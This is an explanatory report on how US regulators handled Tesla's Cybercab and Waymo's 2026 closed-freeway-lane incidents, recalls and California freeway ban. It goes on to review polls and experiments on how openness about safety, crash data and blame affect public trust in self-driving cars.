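NHTSA's audit is the clearest case of special scrutiny, but the Cybercab's design explains it better than Tesla's past does. The audit covered the Cybercab but not Tesla's Model Y robotaxis, which had been running without monitors since January. NHTSA had also challenged Zoox over the same issue, although Zoox had no comparable history of disputes with regulators over driver assistance.

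The school-zone petition fits this explanation less well because it concerns how both models drive. But it came from a member of the public, and NHTSA has investigated other companies over their vehicles' behavior. Waymo has published far more about its safety than Tesla has, but it still had to recall thousands of cars in 2026. In July, Morrison gave all developers until the end of the month to stop their vehicles from interfering with emergency crews, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*.

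Tesla's reputation may have affected decisions that are not public, such as how hard NHTSA's staff press for data in the audit. Moravy's remarks suggest a friendly relationship, and the administration shares Tesla's aim of removing barriers to driverless vehicles. Tesla is charging Cybercab riders while the audit continues, whereas Zoox could not charge for rides until it had its exemption. Tesla took a legal risk that Zoox had backed away from, and as of November NHTSA had not stopped it.

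## California's 2026 freeway ban on Waymo

On November 11, 2026, the California DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway driving was an "imminent hazard to public safety" and ordered the company off the state's freeways. The incidents behind the order had caused no collisions or injuries, and Waymo publishes more about its safety than any competitor. Meanwhile, NHTSA let Tesla charge Cybercab riders during an audit.

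### From the first freeway rides to the June recall

Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in November 2025, after years of testing, as Sataua reported in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (2026). On April 11, 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone. On April 19, Waymo's cars did the same thing five more times. Waymo described these incidents in its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). An internal safety committee began reviewing the incidents on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

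On May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. Elliot Slade, who was riding in one on Highway 101, said it "went through the cones and then sped up straight away", according to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). The police followed his car.

The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. This time Waymo halted freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami. On June 8 its Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo owns them all, so the recall consisted of a public filing and a software update.

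### Why a closed lane is hard for the software

The June filing gives two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

A closed lane often looks like a good place to drive to self-driving software because it is empty, still painted as a lane, and still on the map. Only signs and cones show that it is closed. Drivers in the open lanes are merging and braking, and the software has little time to choose a path.

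A simplified model shows how each cause could send a car through the cones. The software moves into the empty lane if

q × C < p × H

where q is its estimate of the chance that the lane is closed, C is how bad it rates driving in a closed lane, p is the chance of a collision if it stays where it is, and H is how bad it rates that collision. Suppose a merging truck makes p 0.5% and H is 100, so that staying has a cost of 0.5. If the software puts the chance of a closure at only 4% and rates C at 10, entering has a cost of 0.4, and the car drives between the cones. If it recognized the closure with 95% confidence, the cost of entering would be 9.5 and it would stay out. If it still put the chance at 4% but rated C at 50, the cost would be 2, and it would also stay out.

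Waymo has not published how its software weighs such risks, and the real calculation is certainly more complicated. But this explanation fits Slade's account, quoted in The Washington Times (2026), that the car "started freaking out" near the merge.

Waymo began installing the fix on June 16, and every driverless car had it by June 29. The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow the car down if it might already be inside one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and gave remote assistance staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

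A car that gives closures more weight may treat stray cones as closed lanes, and so brake hard in fast traffic or fail to swerve away from a real danger. Waymo has to find a setting that works both for real closures and for these cases, and the situations that matter most are rare.

A police traffic break is even harder to handle. Patrol cars spread across the lanes and slow the traffic behind them while a crew clears debris ahead. The break has no cones or signs, and it moves, so Waymo can't put it on a map. The gap beside a slow patrol car looks like an ordinary chance to overtake. The June fix improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

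Waymo's cars have had a similar problem with school buses. In December 2025 the company recalled software that let cars stop for a bus with its red lights flashing and then drive on before the lights went out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions features designed to keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles, so the cars may have driven on to get out of the bus's way. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations it knew of happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. The inquiry covers nearly 3,000 cars, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

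### The November order

Waymo returned to freeways on June 25 according to its filing, but in late July according to news reports. Both dates may be right if the cars went back before paying riders did. The problem returned within months. Waymo's next recall filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

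The DMV's order cited two events. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo came up behind a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, edged toward an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap to block it, and the Waymo went back into line. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the highway patrol said it had no contact with Waymo about the incident before or afterwards.

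| Incident | Where the details came from | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19: six entries in Phoenix | Waymo's recall filing in June | Restricted freeway driving from April 20 |
| May 18: seven cars in the Bay Area | The same filing, and a passenger in June | Restricted freeway driving the next day, then recalled 3,871 vehicles |
| October 1 to November 6: eight incidents, apparently including US 101 | The DMV for US 101, on November 17; a later recall filing for the rest | Stopped freeway rides nationwide after the DMV's order |
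| November 6: the traffic break on Interstate 280 | A video shot from another car, which a TV station posted on November 10 | Made no mention of it in its main statement |
| November 9: three incidents | The later recall filing | Stopped freeway rides nationwide after the DMV's order |

Waymo's filings are the source for most of these incidents, but they came weeks after the events. Waymo could have told the public about the April entries in Phoenix, for example, before filing. The traffic break became known because someone in the front row of traffic was filming. The highway patrol had not yet commented when *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) described the video on November 11.

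The DMV's order took effect that same day, so publicity may have hurried the department, although three cars among construction workers would have been reason enough to act. The order bars Waymo from carrying passengers or testing without a driver on any freeway in the state. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the public learned of the order six days later, when the department emailed reporters. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesman as saying that the incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the May 18 incidents.

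Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, which the California order did not require. Its statement, carried in MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), began "Safety is at the foundation of everything we do". In it, Waymo noted that the encounters on US 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, but did not mention Interstate 280. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Its filings list 13 entries in the spring and 11 incidents in the autumn, which is hard to describe as isolated.

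Waymo also responded more slowly in November than in May, when it restricted freeway driving within a day of the Bay Area incidents. Four days after three of its cars drove into the closure on US 101, its cars had three more closed-lane incidents.

On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes and has no final fix, so Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways for now. In May, Waymo issued a recall after finding that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road. It also restricted the cars then until it had a permanent fix, tightening the weather limits on where they could drive and updating their maps (NHTSA, 2026).

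The other November recall concerns officers directing traffic by hand at intersections. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's signal, and then something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished installing the recall's fix on November 6, the day of the traffic break, but it was for intersections and would probably not have helped on a freeway.

As of November 30, the freeway ban was still in force and Waymo was still working on the fix. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has not set a date for a decision.

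### Whether the June fix helped

The June update did not solve the problem, and Waymo has not published enough to tell whether it made closed-lane entries rarer. The cars entered closures 13 times in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and had 11 incidents in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9.

Those similar figures are hard to compare because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and the fleet has grown since. The autumn count may also treat several cars in one closure as a single incident. A fair comparison would need the number of freeway miles driven or, better, the number of closures the cars met and avoided. If the cars handled 10,000 closures correctly in the autumn, 11 mistakes would mean a success rate of 99.9%. The DMV would still have to decide whether one mistake in about 900 closures is acceptable when people are working behind the cones.

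### A good average and a repeated failure

Waymo can be right that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the DMV can be right that their freeway driving is hazardous, because the published comparison excludes freeways and counts only crashes. It would not count a car that speeds past a road crew without hitting anyone.

Including freeways would barely change this result. If a Waymo had injured a worker on US 101, the company's injury crashes through June would have risen from 183 to 184, against 1,024 expected from human drivers, and the reduction would still round to 82%. A single crash barely changes an average over 271 million miles, even if everybody would agree that it should have led to a ban.

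The lack of injuries so far is also weak reassurance. If each of the 24 incidents had the same independent chance of a collision, that chance could be as high as 12% and still be consistent with no collisions (1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.12, at the usual 95% confidence). Even if it were 2%, the chance of at least one collision by now would have been 38%. Waymo plans to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months, according to Maxwell. If the cars kept entering closures at the same rate per car, incidents would happen five times as often.

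Waymo also cites 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Of its averages, this is the closest to the risk road crews face, but it is based on city streets, where the cars have encountered people on foot many millions of times. They have encountered crews working behind cones next to 65 mph traffic far less often.

The averages support leaving Waymo's city service alone, and they are also the basis for a fair objection to the ban. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Without the freeway option, some riders will take longer trips through town, and others will drive themselves or call a human driver, who may be more likely to crash than a Waymo. The ban could therefore cause a few injuries while preventing others. But the people it protects are mostly road crews, who never chose to share their workplace with robotaxis, and Waymo has published no freeway crash rate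 that would allow a comparison of the injuries caused and prevented.

### Why Cruise lost its permits and Waymo lost only the freeways

In 2023 the DMV suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and the company failed to tell officials about it. Waymo, which gives more than half a million rides a week across all its markets, lost access only to freeways and kept its city service. The record supports three explanations for this difference better than it supports the idea that the DMV trusts Waymo for being more open.

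In 2023 the department could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), so it had to ask Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily that August. The rules adopted in April 2026 let it ban a company from one type of road. It can do so immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", but must give 30 days' notice on most other grounds, so the phrase is partly the legal test for acting quickly.

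The DMV's old powers were blunt, and it could take away a company's whole permit without distrusting the company. In a less famous case from October 2021, a test car run by Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer, hit a road divider and a traffic sign after a rounding error made its software shut itself off. The DMV quickly withdrew the company's permit, though the Assembly's paper mentions neither injuries nor any attempt to mislead officials. NHTSA later accepted that Pony.ai had corrected the code straight away.

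The harm also differed, since Cruise's car had seriously injured someone and Waymo's had not. Waymo's failure, driving into freeway closures, was easier to isolate because it could happen only on freeways, whereas Cruise's software could have made its mistake on any street where the fleet drove.

Cruise's dishonesty may still have mattered, since its failure to disclose was one of the DMV's two stated grounds for acting against the company. Otherwise, the department might have sought another voluntary deal, which depends on trusting a company's promises. Misrepresenting safety information is still a separate ground for immediate action under DMV rules, and the department did not accuse Waymo of it. Honesty probably spared Waymo a worse outcome, but the DMV did not credit the company's crash data or filings in its statements.

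The DMV could also have suspended Waymo's whole driverless fleet. Its rules allow it to suspend any vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving software, and the entire fleet has been under one since November 19. The DMV had not used this power by the end of the month. The size of the service may be a reason. Waymo was already carrying 1.37 million passengers a month in California in September 2025, so stopping the entire service would have disrupted far more people than suspending Cruise did.

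The department seems to have lost confidence in Waymo's repairs. It cited the earlier corrective actions as a reason for the ban, and it now wants evidence before the cars return to freeways. This is a loss of competence trust, caused by the cars' behavior on the road.

### Bryan Reimer's argument about limits

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT's AgeLab, blamed part of the problem on how companies have presented the technology. He told Sataua that people expect robotaxis to work perfectly, and that they shouldn't. He objected to calling the service autonomous when remote staff help the cars, and he thought companies would earn more trust by explaining the limits than by treating the cars as a finished product. He also thought robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand.

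Waymo could answer that it already does much of this. It publishes a comparison with human drivers that no rule requires, its recall filings describe its mistakes by date, and it has acknowledged its remote staff. It introduced freeway rides only after years of practice and brought them back gradually after the first pause. In November it stopped them in states where no regulator had asked it to. Waymo might also reasonably question whether admitting limits wins trust, since its filings led to headlines about 3,900 defective robotaxis.

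Reimer's "always" is too strong, and he offered no data for it in the interview. But his criticism fits Waymo's public statements better than its filings. In its June filing, Waymo plainly stated that its cars could drive into construction zones at speed. The company's November statement to reporters referred to "encounters" and a safety-first approach but did not mention that a similar problem had already led to a recall.

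Explaining the cars' limits would also help riders more than road crews. A passenger who knows that the cars sometimes misread closures can choose another way home on a night with roadworks, but a worker behind the cones on US 101 can't use that information. Keeping the cars off the freeway until they could recognize a closure was the useful step for workers, and the DMV had to order it in November.

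## What surveys and experiments show about openness and acceptance

Bryan Reimer thinks companies would earn more trust by explaining what their cars cannot do. Pollsters kept asking Americans about driverless vehicles while Waymo was publishing its crash record, so their results offer some evidence on this view. Experiments that showed people different messages about the same kind of car come closer to testing it.

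### A flat index

JD Power, a market research company, uses a 100-point index to measure how comfortable American vehicle owners feel with fully automated vehicles. According to JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), the index was 37 in 2023 and 39 in 2024. It was still 39 in April 2026, when 2,898 owners answered an online survey. People had learned more about the technology by then, with 58% correctly identifying full automation, up from 43% in 2024.

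Waymo's published record grew from 7.1 million driverless miles in October 2023 to 271.3 million in June 2026. If that record had reached and persuaded the general public, the index should have risen by more than two points. Most people have probably never seen the figures, though, so the index is a poor guide to how they would react to them. It also combines seven topics, including buying a self-driving car, and excludes people who own no vehicle, who have the most use for a taxi.

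Answers depended heavily on the vehicle's task. In 2026, 54% had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, but only 31% to carry children. Comfort with self-driving trucks hauling goods scored 46, the highest of any topic. Yet only 16% were comfortable sharing the road with a driverless semi-truck, and 43% thought such trucks were less safe than those with human drivers.

Reimer is a founder of the MIT consortium that worked with JD Power on the study, and carmakers and insurers support that consortium. He responded to the flat index by calling for "transparent performance data", rules on deployment and clear accountability. The published results don't show whether any of these would raise the score.

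### What the other polls asked

The Pew Research Center surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,119 US adults from February 17 to 23, 2026. It found that 71% would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car, 16% would be somewhat comfortable, and 7% would be very or extremely comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*).

The 5% who said they had ridden in a self-driving vehicle would correspond to about 13 million people. That is a lot for an industry whose leader gives about half a million rides a week, many of them to regular customers. Some respondents may have counted a trip in a Tesla with driver assistance.

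The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report is a recurring survey of US consumers. In August 2025, about 70% of respondents said they would not ride in a robotaxi, close to Pew's figure, and about half thought Tesla's Full Self-Driving should be illegal, according to Molla (2025), in *As Tesla and Google’s Waymo move forward with autonomous driving*. The survey also found that 78% wanted a rule requiring Tesla's advertisements for the system to show drivers with their hands on the wheel.

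By January 2026 the same pollster had questioned more than 3,000 people. Kothari reports in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* that 52% of those in areas Waymo served thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Parents were more reluctant to let their children ride, with 30% willing in Waymo's areas and 12% elsewhere.

Neither article identifies who runs or pays for these polls or prints the full questions. The wording matters because support for banning a product can depend on whether the question mentions crashes or reminds people that a driver must supervise.

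An older poll shows how much people can rely on familiarity with a company, rather than its record, when deciding whom to trust. In March and April 2018, the car-shopping site Autolist asked 1,326 consumers which company they trusted most to bring a self-driving car to market. An Uber test car had just killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, and Walter Huang had died in a Tesla with Autopilot engaged. Tesla still came first with 32%, followed by Toyota with 15%. Uber got 6% and Waymo less than 1%, while 27% trusted no company (Morris, *The Most Trusted Company For Self-Driving Tech?*).

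Almost nobody in Autolist's poll chose Waymo, even though it had published its first safety report five months earlier. Respondents probably didn't recognize the name, since Autolist had not mentioned the link to Google. Morris concedes that Tesla may have won because it was the best-known name in the field.

The 2018 poll asked people to pick a favorite company, and the 2025 poll asked whether a product should be legal. Together they do not show a collapse in trust in Tesla, because someone could consistently pick Tesla in the first and support a ban in the second.

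### Riders, neighbors and self-selection

In the Pew survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car were very or extremely comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who had not. Riding may make people more comfortable, or people who are already comfortable may be more likely to book rides.

The second explanation could account for the whole gap, even if riding never changes anyone's mind. In a group of 1,000 adults, 70 might be very comfortable from the start. If 50 of the 1,000 take a ride, 20 from the comfortable group and 30 from everybody else, then 40% of riders are very comfortable, compared with 5% of the 950 who have not ridden (50 people). These percentages match Pew's, and they require only that comfortable people be about nine times as likely to take a ride (20 in 70 against 30 in 930).

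A ratio of nine is plausible, given that 43% of Americans would be "not at all" comfortable in a self-driving car and will presumably avoid one. Riding probably also reassures some people, but a single survey can't show how much of the gap comes from the ride.

The gap between places has the same selection problem, except that here Waymo did much of the selecting. It started in cities with mild weather and officials who would let it operate, and people in Phoenix or Austin may have liked the idea more than people elsewhere even before the first car arrived. Pollsters could separate existing opinion from the effect of the service by questioning the same residents before and after a launch, then comparing them with residents of a city still waiting for one. Kothari notes that Waymo planned to enter 11 new cities in 2026, which gave pollsters an opportunity to do this.

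### Answers and behavior

Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, and Full Self-Driving had 1.48 million subscribers by July 2026. These numbers are compatible with polls that show public hostility, because a company needs only a small minority of people to be willing customers. Even if every Full Self-Driving subscriber lived in the United States, they would make up less than 1% of its adults.

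Paying for a ride in a self-driving car is better evidence of a person's own trust than a survey answer, since it costs money, but it is weak evidence that the trust is based on a safety record. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked one group how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they rode in it, and another group the same about a human driver. In the first group, 19 of 449 people (about 4%) would accept a car in the bottom percentile of drivers for safety, while only 1 of 447 people in the second group would accept such a driver. Early customers may include many enthusiasts like these, who would ride whatever the crash data showed.

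Price, waiting times and privacy also affect who books. A cyclist who has to share the lane appears in neither company's customer count.

### Messages that praise a company's honesty

Experiments can give similar groups of people different messages, which polls cannot do and Testa and colleagues could not do with the replies to Cruise's posts. Hurst and Sintov (2022), in *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support*, ran the experiment most directly relevant to openness. In spring 2020, they randomly gave about 940 Americans one of eight messages describing either an autonomous vehicle or its manufacturer.

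Each message described its subject as high or low in integrity and high or low in competence. High integrity meant caring about passengers' safety and the public interest, and being open and transparent. High competence meant having skill, knowledge and technical expertise. The low versions described the opposite. Participants then rated their support for policies favoring the vehicles from 1 to 6 and their intention to use one from 1 to 7.

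People who read a high-integrity message rated their policy support at 4.02 on average, compared with 3.77 among those who read a low-integrity one. Their intention to use the vehicles was 4.76, compared with 4.34. The 95% ranges below are calculated from the published test statistics.

| High version compared with low version | Policy support | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity, of vehicle or maker | +0.25 (0.09 to 0.41) | +0.42 (0.22 to 0.62) |
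| Competence of the vehicle | +0.45 (0.23 to 0.68) | +0.60 (0.31 to 0.89) |
| Competence of the maker | +0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | +0.22 (−0.08 to 0.52) |

Describing the vehicle itself as competent produced the largest gain. Praising the maker's competence had no reliable effect, although the uncertainty ranges are wide enough that it could have worked about as well as praising the maker's integrity.

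This experiment does not prove that openness helps a company. It had no group that read a neutral message, so the whole difference could come from the damage done by calling a company uncaring and secretive. It also combined openness with care for passengers and concern for the public, either of which could have produced the effect alone.

The participants also had no evidence that the messages were true. They read that a manufacturer was open and public-spirited, or that it wasn't, and their ratings of its integrity differed by 1.7 points on a seven-point scale between the two descriptions. A dishonest company could make the same claims, so the experiment measured how a company's presentation affects trust. People may respond more or less strongly to a company that publicly reports its crashes.

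Hurst and Sintov also surveyed 1,691 people about the same four beliefs without trying to change them. Trust in the vehicle's competence, the vehicle's integrity and the maker's competence each predicted whether people intended to ride. Trust in the maker's integrity did not (coefficient 0.01). This may be because the analysis held the other three beliefs fixed. If a company's honesty helps mainly by making people trust its cars, holding that trust fixed would hide the benefit.

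Trust may also overlap with liking self-driving vehicles. In a separate survey of 455 people, feelings about the vehicles, perceived risks and benefits, demographics and familiarity explained 78% of the variation in policy support. Adding trust raised this to 82%. All the samples came from an online panel that was younger, more liberal and better educated than the country's population.

The researchers advise against telling customers directly that a vehicle has integrity, which they consider misleading. They suggest that a car could use passengers' names and ask whether the temperature suits them. That might make riders like the car, but riders would learn nothing from it about how the car behaves near a roadworks crew. The researchers also suggest explaining openly how risky the vehicles are compared with human drivers, which is more useful, though they did not test it.

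### Admitting uncertainty

When people trust a product too much, openness about its limits can succeed by lowering that trust. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, ran an experiment with 90 drivers for the AAA Foundation, a road-safety research charity. Drivers who received information stressing a driver-assistance system's abilities over its limits expected too much of it. A company selling such a system therefore has a commercial reason to play down its limits, despite the safety reason to explain them.

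Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty on Display*, tested ways for a driverless car to communicate its uncertainty to pedestrians in the moment. Twenty-six people in virtual reality headsets tried to cross a street at night as the car approached. In some trials, a screen on the car's front showed that it had detected a pedestrian and whether its confidence was 90% or 20%. In others, the car conveyed its confidence by how it braked. When confidence was low, it slowed sharply, sped up again and then stopped.

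On the questionnaires, people trusted the car more when it conveyed high confidence. In interviews, they disagreed about whether a car should communicate uncertainty at all. Twelve said they would trust a car more if it did, and one took this as a sign of honesty. Eight said they would trust it less, some because they thought such a car should not make mistakes. Another four would trust it more only if the stated confidence was high, and one participant felt insecure even at 95%.

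People also rated the car with the screen as more trustworthy than the one that signaled through its braking, and Luo and colleagues take this as support for telling pedestrians the car's confidence directly. But the car with the screen also braked smoothly, while the other lurched, so the smoother braking may explain some of the difference. The car conveyed its confidence in all four conditions, so the study had no baseline without that information. Four participants mistook the confidence percentage for the battery level.

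The car also stopped every time, even when it was only 20% confident, so pedestrians gained nothing by waiting. To test whether the display improved people's judgment and not just their feelings, the experiment would have needed a car that sometimes failed to stop, and did so more often when its confidence was low.

### How much a car should explain

Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *Information vs situation*, recruited 206 licensed drivers online and showed them two illustrated stories about riding in an automated car. In one, the car braked hard on a highway when another vehicle cut in. In the other, it slowed to 20 km/h on a quiet suburban street for no visible reason, and then a school came into view from behind some trees. Half the participants saw a simple navigation screen throughout, while the other half saw everything the car had detected and its next planned maneuver.

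The fuller screen raised trust a little, mostly after something unexpected had happened. In the suburban story, the two groups differed in trust only at the unexplained slowdown. At that point, a randomly chosen person who saw the fuller screen would report more trust than one from the other group about 61% of the time, counting ties as half. If the screen made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

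Where the car was driving mattered much more. In similar comparisons, people on the suburban street were more comfortable than people on the highway at least 80% of the time.

Participants also chose what they would do in each scene, from checking their phone to taking over the driving. The fuller screen made almost no difference to how much control they gave the car, except when the car slowed near the school. Explanations affected people's feelings more than their choices, at least in this picture-based questionnaire.

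Earlier studies reviewed by Tanevska and colleagues give further reason not to judge an explanation by how much people like it. In a driving simulator, drivers drove poorly when the car announced only what it was doing, such as braking. They drove better and were happier when it gave only the reason. Drivers who received both messages drove most safely but felt worse. In another experiment, when people thought the situation was risky, trust was lowest with the fullest explanations and highest with none. The order reversed when the risk seemed low.

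That result is awkward for Reimer's argument, because companies most need to explain themselves when something looks dangerous. That doesn't mean they should keep quiet, since a rider who loses trust after a good explanation of a real danger has learned something true about the risk.

### How safe is safe enough

Waymo's safety page rests on the assumption that people will accept a robotaxi if it crashes much less often than human drivers do. In three studies with 4,566 people, Shariff and colleagues tried to find out how much less often it would have to crash.

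In one survey, 1,745 Americans from a national panel used a slider to show how much safer than the average human a driver would have to be before they would ride. The scale ran from 0%, the average accident rate, to 100%, no accidents. Half answered about a self-driving taxi and half about a human driver for a ride-hailing company. Only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average. An earlier RAND report had estimated that introducing cars at that level would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting for near-perfect ones.

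The participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, and the safer people thought they were, the safer they required a self-driving car to be. Such high estimates aren't necessarily irrational, although Shariff and colleagues treat them as overconfidence. If nine drivers in ten have one crash each over some period and the tenth has 11, the average is two. Nine of the ten are then safer than average, and half the crashes would disappear if everyone drove like them.

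The second study, with 896 people, avoided this problem by asking participants how their safety ranked among drivers, because no more than half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver. The median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, so many were overrating themselves. People again demanded more of a self-driving car than of a human driver. The researchers also suspect that many people in the first study misread its awkward scale as a ranking, so the first study's exact figures deserve little weight.

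In the third study, researchers told about half of 1,925 online workers that people tend to overrate themselves, with driving as one example. Those workers rated their own driving about 12 percentile points lower. They then accepted a less safe human driver, but their demands on self-driving cars did not fall detectably. Those demands should have fallen if people's high opinion of their own driving were the main reason for them. People may hold machines to a stricter standard regardless of how well they think they drive.

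Agarwal, De Freitas and Morewedge (2024), in *How Automakers Can Address Resistance to Self-Driving Cars*, found that people considered automated cars safe and trustworthy but still thought that they themselves drove better. Someone who thinks this can accept Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes without changing their mind, because the figure compares the cars with the average driver.

Shariff and colleagues conclude that the industry may be wrong to make safety its main selling point, and they suggest advertising convenience instead. They cite research on betrayal in which people reacted especially badly when a protective device caused harm. In one experiment, participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. They accepted nearly twice the total chance of a bad result to avoid a tiny chance of betrayal.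 A company that has promised safety could face the same reaction after a crash.

This is a stronger reason to avoid promises than to withhold data. A forecast that self-driving cars will eliminate 94% of deaths can leave people feeling betrayed, and the researchers show that the figure was never sound, because it relied on the assumption that removing the human driver would prevent every crash involving human error. A company that publishes its crash rate acknowledges that crashes happen. Advertising convenience might well attract riders, but it gives pedestrians and regulators deciding on permits no reason to trust the cars.

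### Spillover from one company's failure

Julian De Freitas, a marketing professor at Harvard Business School, tells managers in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* (2025) that people tend to blame the AI first when it fails, and that one failure lowers their trust in other AI systems. He adds that people blame a company more if it overstated what its system could do. The article uses Cruise's crash and Tesla's Autopilot as examples.

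The Florida verdict against Tesla fits the point about overstatement, but the jury also heard other complaints about the company, so the verdict doesn't show how much the marketing alone mattered.

Experiments in another field give firmer support for spillover. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 people on mistakes in government services such as benefits and law enforcement. People generalized an algorithm's mistake more broadly than a human's. For instance, people who hear that a program wrongly refused a benefit tend to doubt other programs more than they would doubt other officials after a clerk's mistake.

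Polls on self-driving cars are consistent with this. The American Automobile Association found that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in one rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, according to Shariff and colleagues. The fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla happened between the two polls. A rise in general fear affects even companies that haven't had a crash, though the figures don't show how much of the rise the crashes caused.

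Some of this generalizing is sensible. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so if one drags a pedestrian, the others might too. Generalizing across companies is less sensible. Chen and Shladover's comparison favored Waymo over Cruise, so anyone who trusted Waymo less because of Cruise's failure would have been wrong about the cars. The California DMV avoided that mistake when it suspended Cruise but let Waymo keep operating.

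Spillover also weakens the reward for openness. A company that publishes everything can still lose customers when a secretive rival has a crash, and the rival gains a little when the open company builds confidence in self-driving vehicles generally. Each has reason to want the other to report honestly, which may help explain why a company that already publishes its data would welcome a rule requiring everyone to do so.

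### Who gets the blame

People seem to judge the same crash more harshly when a machine was driving. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* describes an experiment with six crash scenarios, each with two versions that differed only in whether a human or an autonomous vehicle was in control. In five of the scenarios, participants blamed the autonomous vehicle more than the human driver and trusted it less.

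In the sixth, the result reversed. A follow-up experiment traced this to how easily a human driver could have foreseen the danger. People seem to assign blame according to what they think humans and machines are each good at. The researchers recommend that developers promptly disclose what their vehicles can do, so that these beliefs become more accurate. That is a sensible reason for openness, although their scenarios did not test whether disclosure would have this effect.

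*Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, which De Freitas co-wrote, finds that people can hold a company liable for a crash that was not its autonomous vehicle's fault. They do so because they notice that the human inside was not in control and imagine how the crash might have gone if that person had been driving. Publishing a clear account of fault would not address this reasoning.

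Although a human is supposed to be in control when using driver assistance, a study in the journal *Risk Analysis* found that people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the driver, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*. In the August 2025 poll that Molla reported, nearly 90% thought Tesla would be at least partly to blame for deaths involving Full Self-Driving, though "at least partly" is an easy phrase to agree with. The Florida jury also found Tesla partly to blame, but it put most of the responsibility on the driver.

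These experiments all questioned members of the public, whose reactions may differ from those of officials who review crash reports. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) tested a different kind of official, 933 American trial judges. The judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one and considered identical injuries more serious when a self-driving vehicle had caused them.

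The finding is only a hint about how regulators think, because judges usually rule on one crash after the harm, while a licensing official can look at a whole fleet's record and set conditions in advance. It suggests that legal training and experience don't remove the bias. A company would also struggle to overcome the bias by being open, because the judges were reacting to the kind of vehicle and not to its maker's honesty.
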